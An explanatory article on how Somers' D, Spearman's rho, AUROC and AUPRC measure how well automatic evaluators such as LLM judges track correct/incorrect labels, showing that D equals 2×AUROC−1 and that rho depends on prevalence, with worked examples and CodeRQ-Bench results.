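# Somers' D, Spearman's rho, AUROC and AUPRC as measures of how well an automatic evaluator tracks correctness

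## Scoring an evaluator against correct and incorrect labels

Somers' D, Spearman's rho, AUROC and AUPRC are statistics that measure how well an automatic evaluator tracks correctness. An automatic evaluator is any procedure that scores outputs, such as quiz answers, computer programs or chains of reasoning, and is meant to give correct ones higher scores. The evaluator might be a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs (an "LLM judge"), a verifier that checks the steps of a solution, or a confidence score from the answering model. To test an evaluator, researchers collect outputs, have people label each one correct or incorrect, and compute a statistic from the scores and labels.

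The four statistics work differently, at least on the surface. Somers' D compares how often the evaluator scores a correct output above an incorrect one with how often it does the reverse. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of raw scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how free of incorrect outputs the evaluator's ranking stays as one reads down from the top.

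Such scores are commonly used for selective answering, where a system attaches a confidence score to each answer and the user rejects answers below some threshold. This only helps if correct answers tend to get higher scores. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that about 60% report AUROC. It also found that 91% of the papers take their correct/incorrect labels from an automated judge, which is itself an evaluator, and that only 14 of those 61 papers check the judge against human judgments.

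*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews 24 papers on LLM judges. It finds that papers report several rank correlations together when the judge gives graded scores, and accuracy or similar measures when it gives yes/no verdicts. Comparing a graded score with a yes/no label falls between these two cases, which may be why papers that do this use both kinds of measure.

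### Why accuracy at one cut-off is not enough

The simplest comparison is to pick a cut-off, treat every output that scores at or above it as correct, and compute accuracy, the share of outputs for which this verdict matches the label. Accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives every correct output a score between 0.8 and 0.9 and every incorrect one a score between 0.6 and 0.7. The scores separate the two classes perfectly, but with a cut-off of 0.5 every output counts as correct, so the accuracy equals the share of outputs that are correct.

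Real scores behave this way too. Ilia and Aziz tested ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference answer, as an evaluator of one model's replies to trivia questions. For the same answers and the same scores, it was among the good evaluators with a cut-off of 0.1 and among the middling ones with a cut-off of 0.3.

Accuracy also overstates the quality of a judge that always guesses the larger class. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which 10 of 100 items are positive and a judge that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.90. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a similar case in practice. They had 14 language models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of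 it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

A judge with exactly those two figures has an accuracy of 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 0.91. A judge that approves everything without reading it gets 0.925. Of the 14 judges, Gemini 2.5-Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%), for an accuracy of about 0.82. Accuracy therefore does not measure how well scores track correctness, because it ranks a judge with no information first. Perhaps some users would still prefer that judge, if false rejections do them a lot of harm.

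### The confusion matrix and its rates

Once there is a cut-off, four counts describe everything the evaluator got right and wrong. Together they make up the confusion matrix.

| | Score at or above the cut-off | Score below the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Label: positive** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| **Label: negative** | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The "positive" class is the one that one is trying to find, which may be the incorrect one. Jain and colleagues treated valid feedback as positive. *ReCEval* (2023), which introduced one of the reasoning evaluators below, compared scores with a variable that equals 1 when a reasoning chain contains an error. Some measures change when the classes are swapped, so a paper has to state which class it treats as positive.

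The rates that matter most are these:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives that the evaluator catches.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of negatives that it wrongly lets through.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of positives among the outputs it accepts.
- Prevalence, written p, is the share of positives in the whole set, and q = 1 − p.

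Each of the first two rates looks inside a single class, so adding more negatives of the same kind leaves both unchanged. Precision mixes the classes. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* makes the dependence explicit by rewriting the usual measures in terms of prevalence and the rates within each class:

accuracy = p · TPR + q · (1 − FPR)

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + q · FPR)

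*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations (the positive class).

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
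| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy, but a judge that never flagged anything would score higher than both, at 0.917. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models commit violations. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. Precision is low for both judges mostly because violations are rare. If half the responses were violations and Judge A kept the same TPR and FPR, its precision would rise from 0.32 to 0.84.

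In the table, Judge A catches more violations than Judge B but also raises more false alarms. Lowering a single scorer's cut-off has the same effect, so one confusion matrix per judge is not enough to tell whether A is a better evaluator or only a stricter one.

### Pairs of outputs

Comparing outputs with each other avoids the need for a cut-off. A pair made up of one correct and one incorrect output is concordant if the correct output has the higher score, discordant if it has the lower score, and tied if the scores are equal. Two outputs with the same label are not counted as a pair, because their labels don't indicate which should score higher. A set with m correct and n incorrect outputs therefore has m × n pairs to count.

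We can calculate the four statistics by hand in a small example. Two evaluators score the same ten outputs, three of which are correct, and neither gives two outputs the same score. Place 1 goes to the output with the highest score.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1 | **correct** | **correct** | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | **correct** | incorrect |
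| Evaluator 2 | incorrect | incorrect | **correct** | **correct** | **correct** | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

With "correct" as the positive class, prevalence is 0.3 and there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. Evaluator 1 puts correct outputs in places 1, 2 and 9. The one in place 9 forms a discordant pair with the incorrect output in place 3 and a concordant pair with the one in place 10. Evaluator 2 puts two incorrect outputs first, followed by all three correct ones. It is not obvious which evaluator a good statistic should score higher.

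### A published example: CodeRQ-Bench

CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Output Correctness*, is a convenient example with real data. Each item consists of a coding task and a language model's chain of reasoning and final output. An evaluator scores how likely the reasoning is to be correct, from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues ran seven evaluators on four datasets and reported all four statistics for every combination, averaged over three runs.

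| Dataset | Task | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoderEval-RE | writing a function | 70 | 160 | 30% | 11,200 |
| SWEbench-RE | adding a feature to a software project | 21 | 90 | 19% | 1,890 |
| ClassEval-RE | summarising code | 112 | 27 | 81% | 3,024 |
| DebugBench-RE | deciding whether code has a bug | 153 | 99 | 61% | 15,147 |

The spread in the fifth column is useful because "correct" is the minority class in the first two datasets and the majority class in the other two.

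The seven evaluators use different methods. ReCEval breaks the reasoning into small units and uses a language-inference model to test whether each follows from the rest. SocREval has a language model write its own answer before grading the candidate. CaSE judges each step for relevance and coherence using only what came before it. LLM-as-Judge simply asks a language model for an overall score. MAD\* has a verifier and a defender debate before an arbiter, and AutoRace\* derives grading criteria from examples of faulty reasoning. The asterisks mark methods whose original yes/no output Li and colleagues converted into a score. Their own evaluator, VERA, has a language model check technical claims using web search, then subtracts points if the reasoning handles an ambiguous task badly.

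The labels come from two sources. For ClassEval-RE and DebugBench-RE, GPT-4o wrote the reasoning and three expert annotators judged it. The annotators first agreed on written rules covering comprehension, analysis, conclusion and consistency, then labelled the items independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before discussion was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for ClassEval-RE and 0.95 for DebugBench-RE. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators never differ. They had to settle 6 items (4.32%) in ClassEval-RE and 9 (3.57%) in DebugBench-RE.

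CoderEval-RE and SWEbench-RE come from *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and contain reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1, labelled by different annotators. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied why reasoning goes wrong when programs fail their tests. Four experienced developers, working in two groups, examined 262 such cases from three models, and four students labelled the other 551, with two students per case. Agreement was lower than in the newer datasets, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure for two raters, related to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.82 for the developers and averages above 0.7 for the students.

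The developers could see the test results and error messages while they judged the reasoning, and this may have shaped the labels. On CoderEval, they labelled the reasoning correct for all 70 DeepSeek-R1 programs that passed and incorrect for all 160 that failed. The other two models show no such perfect match on the same tasks; for Gemini 2.0, 18 of 59 passing programs had reasoning labelled incorrect. DeepSeek-R1's labels don't match the test results on SWE-bench either, where only 7 programs passed but 21 reasoning chains were labelled correct. Li and colleagues also compared the seven evaluators with the correctness of the final code instead of the reasoning, and the CoderEval-RE figures were identical to the last decimal. An evaluator's score on CoderEval-RE therefore measures how well it predicts test results, and the dataset cannot show that an evaluator detects bad reasoning behind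 good code.

CodeRQ-Bench also illustrates the problem with cut-offs. To study failures, Li and colleagues turned the scores of three evaluators (ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE) into yes/no verdicts by splitting each scale at its midpoint. Incorrect chains scored high 709 times and correct chains scored low 360 times, for a total of 1,069 mismatches with the labels. The benchmark has 732 chains, 376 of them incorrect. If each evaluator scored each chain once, 1,127 of the 2,196 verdicts were right, one fewer than if every verdict had been "incorrect". Together, the evaluators passed 66% of the correct chains and 63% of the incorrect ones. Poor ordering surely explains part of this result, but part may come from scores that sit too high or too low for the midpoint to be a sensible cut-off, and the mismatch counts do not separate the two.

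The four statistics that Li and colleagues report avoid this problem because none of them needs a chosen cut-off. Li and colleagues call them "rank-based and discriminative metrics", evidently meaning Somers' D and Spearman's rho by the first term and AUROC and AUPRC by the second. VERA comes first on every statistic in all four datasets, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate strengths, rank consistency and discriminative ability.

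Others make similar distinctions. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, uses a correlation coefficient to measure the "association" between scores and yes/no human judgements, and AUROC to measure how well the scores distinguish yes from no. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, divides the field's measures into correlation metrics and classification metrics, and distrusts correlation metrics because they are hard to translate into quantities such as the share of bad responses an evaluator will catch.

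The division between "rank-based" and "discriminative" measures makes sense when people grade outputs from 1 to 5, because an evaluator could reliably separate the 1s from the 5s and still misorder everything in between. A yes/no label only orders correct outputs above incorrect ones, and putting them in that order is also what it means to discriminate between them. Rao and Callison-Burch prove that five popular coefficients, including Spearman's rho, are always equal when both the verdict and the label are yes/no, and they warn that reporting several creates an "illusion of corroborating evidence". The proof doesn't cover the evaluators in CodeRQ-Bench, which give graded scores. But it is a reason to question whether the two kinds of measure differ when the label is only correct or incorrect, and so how many separate findings VERA's four first places amount to.

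## Somers' D and AUROC: the same count of pairs on two scales

When the label is either correct or incorrect, Somers' D and AUROC are the same measurement on different scales. Both are calculated from the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs, and D always equals 2 × AUROC − 1. A paper that reports D as evidence about ranking and AUROC as evidence about discrimination has reported one result twice. This is easy to miss from the definitions, because D is defined as a measure of association between ordered variables and AUROC as the area under the ROC curve.

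### Somers' D

Robert Somers proposed the statistic in the *American Sociological Review* in 1962. For an evaluator's scores and yes/no labels, the formula is

D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect output)

Tied pairs add nothing to the numerator but stay in the denominator. D is 1 if every correct output outscores every incorrect one, −1 if every incorrect output outscores every correct one, and 0 if there are equally many concordant and discordant pairs.

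In the example with ten outputs, Evaluator 1 ranks the correct outputs in places 1 and 2 above all seven incorrect ones, and the third, in place 9, above only one. That gives 15 concordant pairs and 6 discordant ones. Evaluator 2 ranks each of the three correct outputs above five incorrect ones and below two, which also gives 15 and 6. So D is (15 − 6) / 21 = 0.429 for both.

Somers' D also works for labels with more than two values, and the general definition explains some of its odder behaviour. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, builds it from Kendall's tau-a, an older measure of agreement between two orderings. To compute tau-a, take every pair of items, including those with the same label. Count +1 if the two variables X and Y order the pair the same way, −1 if they order it in opposite ways, and 0 if the pair is tied on either variable. The average over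 all pairs is τ(X,Y). Somers' D is then

D(Y|X) = τ(X,Y) / τ(X,X)

where X is the label and Y is the score. A variable always agrees with itself, so τ(X,X) is just the share of pairs whose labels differ. The ten outputs form 45 pairs, 21 of which have different labels. That gives τ(X,Y) = 9/45 = 0.2 and τ(X,X) = 21/45 = 0.467, and the ratio is 0.429 as before. The division removes the pairs that the label cannot order.

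Newson likes D partly because it can be explained in plain words as a difference between two probabilities. When one correct and one incorrect output are drawn at random, each evaluator scores the correct one higher 71.4% of the time and lower 28.6% of the time, and D is the difference.

If an evaluator gives only yes/no verdicts, D equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Collot and colleagues therefore in effect used Somers' D to choose between their two judges of safety violations.

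### Building the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The name comes from signal detection theory, and medical statisticians use the curve to study diagnostic tests.

The ROC curve starts in the bottom left corner, with the cut-off above the highest score. The evaluator accepts nothing there, so both rates are 0. The cut-off then moves down past one output at a time. With m correct and n incorrect outputs, each correct output moves the curve up by 1/m and each incorrect one moves it right by 1/n. Once the cut-off has passed every output, both rates are 1 and the curve ends in the top right corner.

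For the two evaluators, with "correct" as the positive class, the steps are as follows.

| Outputs accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1, true positive rate | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator 1, false positive rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 1 |
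| Evaluator 2, true positive rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator 2, false positive rate | 0 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 1 |

Evaluator 1's curve rises vertically to 2/3, stays at that height almost to the right edge, and then rises to 1. Evaluator 2's curve runs along the bottom to 2/7, rises vertically to 1, and stays there. The curves cross, so neither evaluator is better at every cut-off. If a user can tolerate no incorrect outputs, Evaluator 1 gives them two of the three correct ones and Evaluator 2 gives them none. If they can tolerate two incorrect outputs, Evaluator 2 gives them all three correct ones and Evaluator 1 still gives them only two.

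AUROC is the area under each curve. Every step to the right adds a column of width 1/7, as tall as the curve at that point. Evaluator 1 has six columns of height 2/3 and one of height 1, for an area of 15/21, or 0.714. Evaluator 2 has two columns of height 0 and five of height 1, for the same area. A perfect evaluator's curve goes up the left side and along the top, so the area under it is 1. Random scores give a curve that follows the diagonal on average, with an area of 0.5.

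### Why the area counts pairs

Both evaluators also have 15 concordant pairs out of 21, because the area under the curve is the share of concordant pairs. The square containing the curve can be divided into a grid with one column for each incorrect output, starting with the highest-scoring on the left, and one row for each correct output, starting with the highest-scoring at the bottom. Each cell stands for one pair and has an area of 1/(m × n). A cell lies below the curve exactly when the falling cut-off reaches the correct output before the incorrect one, that is, when the correct output has the higher score. If the two outputs have the same score, the cut-off passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally, so a tied pair counts half.

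Newson draws this grid for data on 52 American cars and 22 others. The "test" is fuel consumption and the "disease" is being made in the USA. The grid has 52 × 22 = 1,144 cells, with a plus sign where the American car uses more fuel, a minus sign where it uses less and a zero where the two are equal. The ROC curve, drawn over the grid, has the plus signs below it and the minus signs above it, and it cuts the blocks of zeros in half. The area under the curve is 0.729. Weight is a better predictor, with an area of 0.875.

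This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is equivalent to Wilcoxon's rank-sum statistic. U is the number of pairs in which the positive item scores higher than the negative one, plus half a point for each tie, so AUROC is U / (m × n). In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982), Hanley and McNeil explained to radiologists that the area is the probability that a reader rates a random diseased patient with greater suspicion than a random healthy one, and that Wilcoxon's statistic estimates the same probability.

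The rank-sum version gives the same count without comparing pairs. It ranks the outputs from 1 for the lowest score upwards, adds up the ranks of the m correct ones, and subtracts m(m + 1)/2. Without ties, an output's rank is the number of outputs that score no higher than it does, including itself. The ranks of the correct outputs therefore add up to their wins over incorrect outputs, plus 1 + 2 + … + m for the correct outputs among themselves. Evaluator 1's correct outputs have ranks 10, 9 and 2, and Evaluator 2's have ranks 8, 7 and 6. Both sets add up to 21, and subtracting 6 leaves 15. For the weights in Newson's car data, the American cars' ranks add up to 2,379.5. Subtracting 1,378 leaves 1,001.5 of the 1,144 pairs, or 0.875 again.

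The calculation uses only the order of the scores. LMU's *AUC & Mann-Whitney-U Test*, a set of lecture slides on machine learning, introduces AUROC as "a rank-based metric" for this reason. Li and colleagues evidently meant that term for Somers' D and Spearman's rho, but it fits AUROC just as well. Software can also compute all of these statistics in one pass over the data. Newson (2006), in *Efficient Calculation of Jackknife Confidence Intervals for Rank Statistics*, gives a fast algorithm for counting concordant and discordant pairs, and uses the totals to compute Kendall's tau, Somers' D, the ROC area and several other statistics.

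### Converting one into the other

The conversion takes three lines of algebra. Let c, d and t be the shares of concordant, discordant and tied pairs, so that c + d + t = 1. Then

AUROC = c + t/2

D = c − d

Replacing t with 1 − c − d in the first line gives AUROC = (1 + c − d)/2, and therefore

D = 2 × AUROC − 1

The algebra requires only yes/no labels and half credit for ties. It holds for any class sizes, any number of outputs and any shape of score distribution.

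The CodeRQ-Bench results from Li and colleagues make this relationship easy to check. Here are six of their 28 combinations of evaluator and dataset.

| Evaluator | Dataset | AUROC | 2 × AUROC − 1 | Somers' D as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERA | CoderEval-RE | 0.6905 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 |
| ReCEval | CoderEval-RE | 0.5627 | 0.1254 | 0.1255 |
| VERA | SWEbench-RE | 0.6399 | 0.2798 | 0.2799 |
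| CaSE | SWEbench-RE | 0.4878 | −0.0244 | −0.0243 |
| AutoRace\* | ClassEval-RE | 0.6250 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| CaSE | DebugBench-RE | 0.6769 | 0.3538 | 0.3538 |

The other 22 combinations also match to within 0.0001, a difference that rounding to four decimals can easily produce. Averaging over three runs preserves the match, because the average of 2 × AUROC − 1 is 2 × the average AUROC − 1.

Ranking evaluators by D therefore gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC. If VERA has the highest AUROC on a dataset, it must also have the highest D there, so four of its 16 first places are repeats and add no evidence.

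Treating D and AUROC as different kinds of measure can also lead to misreading small changes. When Li and colleagues removed the part of VERA that scales its penalty by the task's ambiguity, they reported nearly identical rank correlations but slightly lower discriminative performance. Averaged over the datasets, D fell from 0.3785 to 0.3784, AUROC from 0.6893 to 0.6892, and AUPRC from 0.6120 to 0.6111. The drop in discriminative performance therefore comes almost entirely from AUPRC.

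The scale affects how large an improvement looks. On CoderEval-RE, VERA's D is 172% higher than that of the best baseline, SocREval (0.3811 against 0.1399), but its AUROC is only 21% higher (0.6905 against 0.5700). Both percentages describe the same gain of about 1,350 pairs out of 11,200. D is zero for a useless evaluator, which Newson counts as an advantage, but this also means that percentage improvements over a weak baseline can be very large. The plain difference is safer to quote, though a difference in D is twice the difference in AUROC.

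I would still see one use for computing both, which is to catch mistakes.

If the Somers' D and AUROC values in a table for yes/no labels depart from the identity by more than rounding error, someone has probably treated ties differently in the two calculations or given a function its inputs in the wrong order.

### Prevalence drops out

Neither Somers' D nor AUROC depends on how common correct outputs are, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Both are computed from pairs of one correct and one incorrect output.

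We can see this by replacing each incorrect output in the example with ten copies of it. This gives 3 correct and 70 incorrect outputs, and prevalence falls from 30% to about 4%. Evaluator 1 now has 150 concordant and 60 discordant pairs out of 210, so its AUROC is still 0.714 and its D is still 0.429. The ROC curve is unchanged because each step to the right has become ten steps of 1/70. Kendall's tau-a falls from 0.2 to 0.03 because most pairs now consist of two incorrect outputs.

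The proviso often fails in practice. Harder tasks lower the share of correct outputs, and they may also change what the incorrect ones look like. VERA's AUROC is 0.64 on SWEbench-RE, where 19% of the reasoning is correct, and 0.71 on ClassEval-RE, where 81% is. Differences in the tasks, the models that wrote the reasoning, the labelling or chance could explain this gap, but prevalence alone cannot. Whether a good statistic should ignore prevalence is a separate, disputed question.

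### Which variable goes first

Somers' D is asymmetric. If the label is X, dividing by τ(X,X) means the denominator counts only pairs with different labels. If the score is X instead, the denominator counts pairs with different scores, and the identity with AUROC no longer holds.

In the example with ten outputs, no two scores are equal, so all 45 pairs go into the swapped denominator. Both evaluators get 9/45 = 0.2 instead of 0.429, and even a perfect evaluator would get 21/45 = 0.467. With untied scores, the swapped D cannot exceed the share of pairs whose labels differ. In a large sample that share is about 2pq, which is at most one half and smaller when the classes are uneven. For CodeRQ-Bench the ceiling would be 0.48 on DebugBench-RE and 0.31 on SWEbench-RE, so a flawless evaluator with untied scores would seem to do much worse on SWEbench-RE.

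The terms that software uses make this mistake easy. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, somersd(x, y) calculates D(Y|X) and treats x as the independent variable. People who think of an evaluator as predicting the label are likely to treat the score as the independent variable and put it first. To get the D that matches AUROC, they need to put the label first, as in somersd(labels, scores). According to SciPy's documentation, its convention for rows and columns is also the opposite of the one in Somers's original paper.

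Other packages have their own conventions. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Somers' D* describes two R functions. SomersDelta takes a table and by default treats the row variable as dependent, so a user with labels in the rows has to set the direction to "column". The function somers2 takes the scores first and the labels second, and returns both AUROC and D. For a model that predicts low birth weight in 189 births, the two functions agree on a D of 0.438, and AUROC is 0.719. A quick test for any unfamiliar function is to give it untied scores that separate the classes perfectly, which should return 1.

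### Kendall's tau-b and Goodman–Kruskal gamma

Two related statistics have the same numerator as D but treat ties differently. A toy example from the University of Virginia Library illustrates all the variants. Two incorrect outputs and one correct output score 0.2, and another correct output scores 0.8. This gives two concordant pairs, no discordant pairs, and two ties between a correct and an incorrect output.

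| Statistic | Denominator | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somers' D, label as X | pairs with different labels: 4 | 0.50 |
| Somers' D, score as X | pairs with different scores: 3 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau-b | √(4 × 3) | 0.58 |
| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | concordant + discordant pairs: 2 | 1.00 |

Tau-b corrects for ties on both variables, whereas D, according to the SAS software manual, corrects only for ties on the independent variable. In size, tau-b is the geometric mean of the two versions of D, so the ceiling on one version also limits tau-b, though less severely. With untied scores, a perfect evaluator of the ten outputs would have a tau-b of only 0.68. On a mailing list for users of the statistics package Stata, Newson (2006) also objected that tau-b, unlike D, cannot be interpreted as a difference between probabilities.

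Gamma leaves out every tied pair, so it is 1 in the toy example even though the evaluator gives three of the four outputs the same score. Gonzalez and Nelson, in *Measuring ordinal association in situations that contain tied scores*, argue for excluding ties that the method of data collection forces. Yes/no labels force ties in this way, which supports leaving same-label pairs out of D. The same argument supports excluding ties that a coarse rating scale forces, as gamma does. That seems too generous for judging an evaluator, since a tie doesn't help a user choose between two outputs.

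### How Somers' D entered reasoning evaluation

Somers' D became a standard choice for testing evaluators of reasoning because of the ceiling on tau. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, such as how closely each step matches the problem statement and whether steps contradict each other. To compare these scores with labels, they preferred D to Kendall's tau and tau-b because ties in an unevenly distributed label limit the values that tau can take. If half of the reasoning chains contain an error and no scores are tied, tau-a cannot exceed about 0.5 and tau-b about 0.71.

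Golovneva and colleagues used yes/no labels. For one group of datasets, they damaged some reference solutions with 12 kinds of artificial error, such as a repeated step, and the label recorded whether a solution was damaged. For another group, expert annotators looked for nine types of error in reasoning by language models, and the label recorded whether a particular type was present. With labels like these, every D in their tables is an AUROC on a different scale. On EntailmentBank, a dataset of deductive reasoning, their semantic-similarity scores reached a D of 0.955 and the best older metric reached 0.453, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.73.

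These numbers are best cases, because Golovneva and colleagues report the highest significant value across the kinds of error in each dataset. The label marks the presence of an error, while the scores run from 0 for failure to 1 for perfection, so a good score should have a negative D. The published values for good scores are positive, so presumably the calculation reversed one of the two variables. Reversing either one turns D into −D and AUROC into 1 − AUROC, while reversing both leaves D and AUROC unchanged.

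More recent work uses D with graded labels, where it no longer reduces to a single AUROC. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) had five language models reason about 8,600 factual claims. They then made zero to six damaging changes, drawn from 14 types, to each piece of reasoning and lowered its label by 0.1 for each change, giving seven levels of quality from 1.0 down to 0.4.

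Seven levels form 21 combinations of a better and a worse level. Each combination has its own AUROC, and D is the average of the 21 values of 2 × AUROC − 1, weighted by the number of pairs in each combination. Some combinations are easy to tell apart, such as intact reasoning and reasoning with six changes, while others are hard, such as three changes and four.

As a result, D values for yes/no labels can't be compared with D values for graded labels. Suppose the seven levels are equally common, and an evaluator always scores intact reasoning above damaged reasoning but orders the damaged pieces at random. Its D would be 1 with yes/no labels. With graded labels, it would order 6 of the 21 combinations of levels perfectly and have an expected D of zero on the other 15, so its overall D would be about 6/21, or 0.29.

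Nandi and colleagues found that their own evaluator, MarODE, had a D between 0.24 and 0.29 across the five models, while the average of the ROSCOE scores had a D between 0.06 and 0.10. They point out that ROSCOE did almost perfectly on its own artificial errors, and take the drop as a sign that it mainly detects the errors it was designed for. That may well be true, but some of the drop probably comes from the change of label and from no longer picking the best result across error types. The comparison between MarODE and ROSCOE is more reliable, because both were tested against the same graded labels.

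The size of MarODE's advantage again depends on the scale. Nandi and colleagues report a 235% to 279% increase in correlation over the average of the ROSCOE scores. The largest is from 0.069 to 0.262, on claims from the LIAR dataset with one worked example in the prompt. Converting these values with (1 + D)/2 shows that MarODE ordered 63% of the pairs correctly and ROSCOE 53%, counting each tie as half correct.

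## Spearman's rho when the label has only two values

With a yes/no label, Spearman's rho provides little independent check on Somers' D and AUROC, even though it is a correlation between ranks and they count pairs of outputs. If no two scores are equal, rho is D multiplied by a factor that depends almost entirely on prevalence. Rho therefore changes when the mix of correct and incorrect outputs changes, even if the evaluator separates them equally well.

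### From ranks to a formula

Charles Spearman proposed the coefficient in 1904. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the outputs' ranks by score and their ranks by label, which is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. Tied outputs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. With a yes/no label, all the incorrect outputs tie with each other, as do all the correct ones. In the example with ten outputs, where rank 1 is the lowest, the seven incorrect outputs occupy ranks 1 to 7 and get 4 each. The three correct ones occupy ranks 8 to 10 and get 9 each.

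The formula for rho takes four steps, with n outputs of which m are correct, p = m/n and q = 1 − p.

1. The label ranks take two values, which are always n/2 apart. Shifting or rescaling a variable leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged, so 0 and 1 can replace 4 and 9.
2. The covariance of a 0/1 label with the score ranks is pq(M₁ − M₀), where M₁ and M₀ are the mean score ranks of the correct and incorrect outputs. The label's standard deviation is √(pq). If s is the standard deviation of the score ranks, then rho = √(pq) × (M₁ − M₀) / s.
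3. The rank-sum version of AUROC gives M₁ = AUROC × (n − m) + (m + 1)/2. The same argument for the incorrect outputs gives M₀ = (1 − AUROC) × m + (n − m + 1)/2. Subtracting leaves M₁ − M₀ = (n/2)(2 × AUROC − 1), which is (n/2) × D.
4. Untied scores have the ranks 1 to n, whose standard deviation is s = √((n² − 1)/12).

Putting these together gives

rho = D × √(3pq) × n/√(n² − 1)

The last factor is 1.005 for ten outputs and 1.00005 for a hundred, so it rarely matters. Only step 4 needs untied scores. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that AUROC is a rescaled mean rank, and that this holds with ties if tied outputs share their average rank. The relationship fails if tied outputs all take the lowest rank in their group.

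The score ranks of the three correct outputs add up to 21 for both evaluators, so their mean is 7, and the mean for the incorrect outputs is 34/7, or 4.86. The gap of 2.14 is 5 × 0.429, as step 3 requires. With √(pq) = 0.458 and s = 2.87, rho is 0.342 for both evaluators, so it cannot distinguish them either.

Many textbooks give a shortcut formula for rho, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an output's two ranks. It is only valid without ties, so it is never valid for a yes/no label. For both evaluators it gives 0.455 instead of 0.342. For scores unrelated to the label, it gives about 0.18 instead of 0.

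### Why a perfect evaluator falls short of 1

With untied scores, the highest possible rho is √(3pq), apart from the small-sample factor. A perfect evaluator, which has a D of 1, reaches this value.

| Prevalence | Highest possible rho | Rho when AUROC is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The table also covers prevalences above one half, because swapping p and q leaves the product unchanged. For example, a dataset with 99% correct outputs has the same ceiling as one with 1%.

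The ceiling exists because outputs with the same label have different scores. A perfect evaluator of the ten outputs gives the correct ones ranks 8, 9 and 10, but all three have the same label rank. Pearson's correlation treats this spread within a class as unexplained variation. In a large sample, the spread within the two classes makes up p³ + q³ of the total variance of the score ranks. The remaining share is 1 − p³ − q³ = 3pq, and the ceiling is its square root. A quarter of the variance is unexplained when the classes are equal in size, and 97% is unexplained when only 1% of outputs are correct, nearly all of it from the spread among the incorrect outputs.

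Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025) point out in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* that a perfect evaluator's score determines the label, but not the other way round. Rho is the same whichever variable comes first, so it could equal 1 for every perfect evaluator only by ignoring failures to predict the score from the label. Every symmetric coefficient has this limitation, which statisticians call the attainability problem.

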